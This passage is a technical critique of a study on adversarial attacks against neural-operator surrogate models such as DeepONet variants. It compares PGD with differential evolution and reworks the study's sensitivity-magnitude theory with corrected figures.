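| NOMAD | PGD | 16 | 30 | 44 | 82 |
| NOMAD | Differential evolution | 12 | 22 | 50 | 66 |
| S-DeepONet | PGD | 8 | 6 | 22 | 44 |
| S-DeepONet | Differential evolution | 26 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | PGD | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
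| POD-DeepONet | Differential evolution | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Differential evolution won 12 of the 16 comparisons, PGD won three, and they tied in one. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that this test used only 50 cases. That would also explain why the rates for differential evolution differ from those in the main results.

Differential evolution had a much larger computation budget than PGD. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 100 PGD steps take as much computation as 300 runs of the model, whereas the limit for differential evolution ranged from 6,000 to 60,000 runs. PGD took about four seconds per attack on three of the models, while differential evolution took from 30 seconds for one input to five minutes for ten. The gap was smaller on S-DeepONet, where a software incompatibility slowed PGD to 52 seconds.

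Roy and colleagues mention random restarts but don't say how many they used. A gradient step took about 50 milliseconds, so 100 steps would take about five seconds. The recorded times therefore suggest that each attack was run only once.

It is also unclear whether both attacks were allowed the same changes. The study doesn't explain how PGD chose which inputs to change or what range of values it could use. When changing one input, PGD succeeded on NOMAD in 16% of cases and differential evolution in 12%. Either differential evolution missed some successful changes despite thousands of attempts, or PGD was allowed changes that differential evolution wasn't. Trying 41 evenly spaced values for each of the 102 inputs would nearly settle how often changing one input can succeed. This would take 4,182 runs of the model, fewer than differential evolution can use.

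The step size may also have limited PGD. If it used signed steps, 100 steps of 0.01 could move an input by at most 1, but the permitted range is 2 wide. A run that started in the half farther from the better end could not reach that end.

### Are the gradients to blame?

Roy and colleagues attribute PGD's failures to "gradient pathologies", by which they mean gradients that are nearly flat, constant over regions, or close to zero where units saturate. They say dropout can make this worse if it stays on during an attack. Dropout switches off random units, normally only during training, so it would also make the gradient noisy.

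Other results in the same study make this explanation doubtful. The theoretical part assumes that the models are nearly linear over changes of one standard deviation, and reports an error of less than 8% for all four. Gradients should be a very good guide to the best attack on a model that close to linear. S-DeepONet's sensitivities also had a correlation of 0.99 with how often differential evolution chose each heat input. Its derivatives evidently identified the right inputs, yet PGD succeeded against it in only 6% of cases with three inputs.

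Roy and colleagues' explanation for POD-DeepONet doesn't fit its design either. They say its gradient is constant over whole regions because the model selects from a discrete set of patterns. But the 32 patterns are fixed, and the network only predicts how much of each to use. All four models have regions of constant gradient anyway, because they use ReLU units, yet PGD did well on NOMAD.

PGD also fails a standard check for weak attacks, which is whether random changes do more damage. On POD-DeepONet, PGD moved the prediction by 1.8% to 6.1% on average, while random changes moved it by 4.9% to 18.1%. An attack that does worse than random changes is either following a misleading gradient or badly set up, and the near-linearity of the models suggests the set-up is at fault. PgD may have changed the wrong inputs, since it can easily get stuck with a poor choice when the number of inputs it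 can change is limited.

Sun points out that an attack that maximizes the output's movement can't start from the original input. If changing one input by δ moves the output by sδ, the squared movement is s²δ², whose slope is zero at δ = 0. A random start avoids this, but the study doesn't say how it combined random starts with the limit on how many inputs can change.

The comparison shows that a quick PGD test can badly understate what an attacker can do to such a model, though a well-tuned gradient attack might still succeed.

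In a similar comparison on malware detectors, the gradient-sign attack did better. These detectors take yes-or-no features of a program as input. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared an attack that flips one feature per step with a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, which is close to PGD. On one detector, 14% of malware evaded detection under the one-flip attack, barely more than the 12% missed without an attack, while 100% did under the gradient-sign attack. The one-flip attack can still change several features over a run, so the comparison tests small steps more than a strict limit of one feature.

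### Concentration times magnitude

Roy and colleagues explain the differences between their models with two factors. Concentration is how much of the sensitivity lies in a few inputs, which they measure by effective dimension. Magnitude is how strongly the output responds overall. For a linear model whose inputs affect the output at right angles to one another, they prove that the largest relative change from an attack on k inputs is

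$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|s\|_2}{\|f\|_2}\;\rho(k), \qquad \|s\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where s_i is the sensitivity to input i, ε is the largest change to an input, ‖f‖₂ is the length of the original prediction, and ρ(k) is the share of the dense attack's damage that k inputs can do.

Nearly all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is in one input, yet it isn't the easiest model to attack overall. Roy and colleagues explain this by the low magnitude of its sensitivity, which averages 0.0003 per input, compared with 0.0023 for MIMONet. They describe the gap as an order of magnitude.

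But the formula uses the square root of the summed squared sensitivities, not their average. The average is low for POD-DeepONet mainly because about 100 of its inputs have almost no effect on its output. We can calculate the root from the published figures by multiplying the average by 102, which gives the sum of the sensitivities, and then dividing that sum by the square root of the effective dimension.

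| Model | Average sensitivity | Effective dimension | Overall magnitude | Minimum effect of best input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.35 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.93 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.32 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

The overall magnitudes differ by a factor of about 1.4, not 8. These estimates are rough because the published averages have only one or two significant digits and the calculation combines figures averaged over 50 test cases. Rounding alone could put POD-DeepONet's magnitude anywhere from about 0.025 to 0.035. Even so, most of the reported gap comes from averaging over inactive inputs. The same mistake appears in one of the study's tables, which lists the averages under the symbol for the overall magnitude.

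With this correction, the theory predicts the results of one-input attacks better. The last column divides the overall magnitude by the square root of the effective dimension, which gives a lower bound on the effect of the most sensitive input per unit of change. It ranks POD-DeepONet first, S-DeepONet second and the other two almost level, the same order as their success rates of 24.5%, 17.1%, 9.4% and 8.6%. POD-DeepONet is the easiest to attack through a single input, as its low effective dimension suggests. These results support the theory only modestly, because they cover four models and the column gives only lower bounds.

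Attacking ten of POD-DeepONet's inputs instead of one raises the success rate only from 24.5% to 29.6%, because once the attacker has changed the one input that matters, the others add almost nothing. Roy and colleagues also credit the 32 fixed patterns with capping the error. But those patterns capture at least 99.5% of the variation in the training data, so they still allow large errors that look like ordinary flows.

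S-DeepONet has about four sensitive inputs, so changing three shifts its prediction much more than changing one. In the linear theory, the shift grows by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, which is enough to turn a 20% shift into a 35% one. Changing one input already shifted the prediction by more than 20% in 52% of cases, so a moderate increase could push many of them past the 30% threshold. The jump in success from 17.1% to 94.5% therefore exaggerates how much more the prediction shifts when three inputs are changed.
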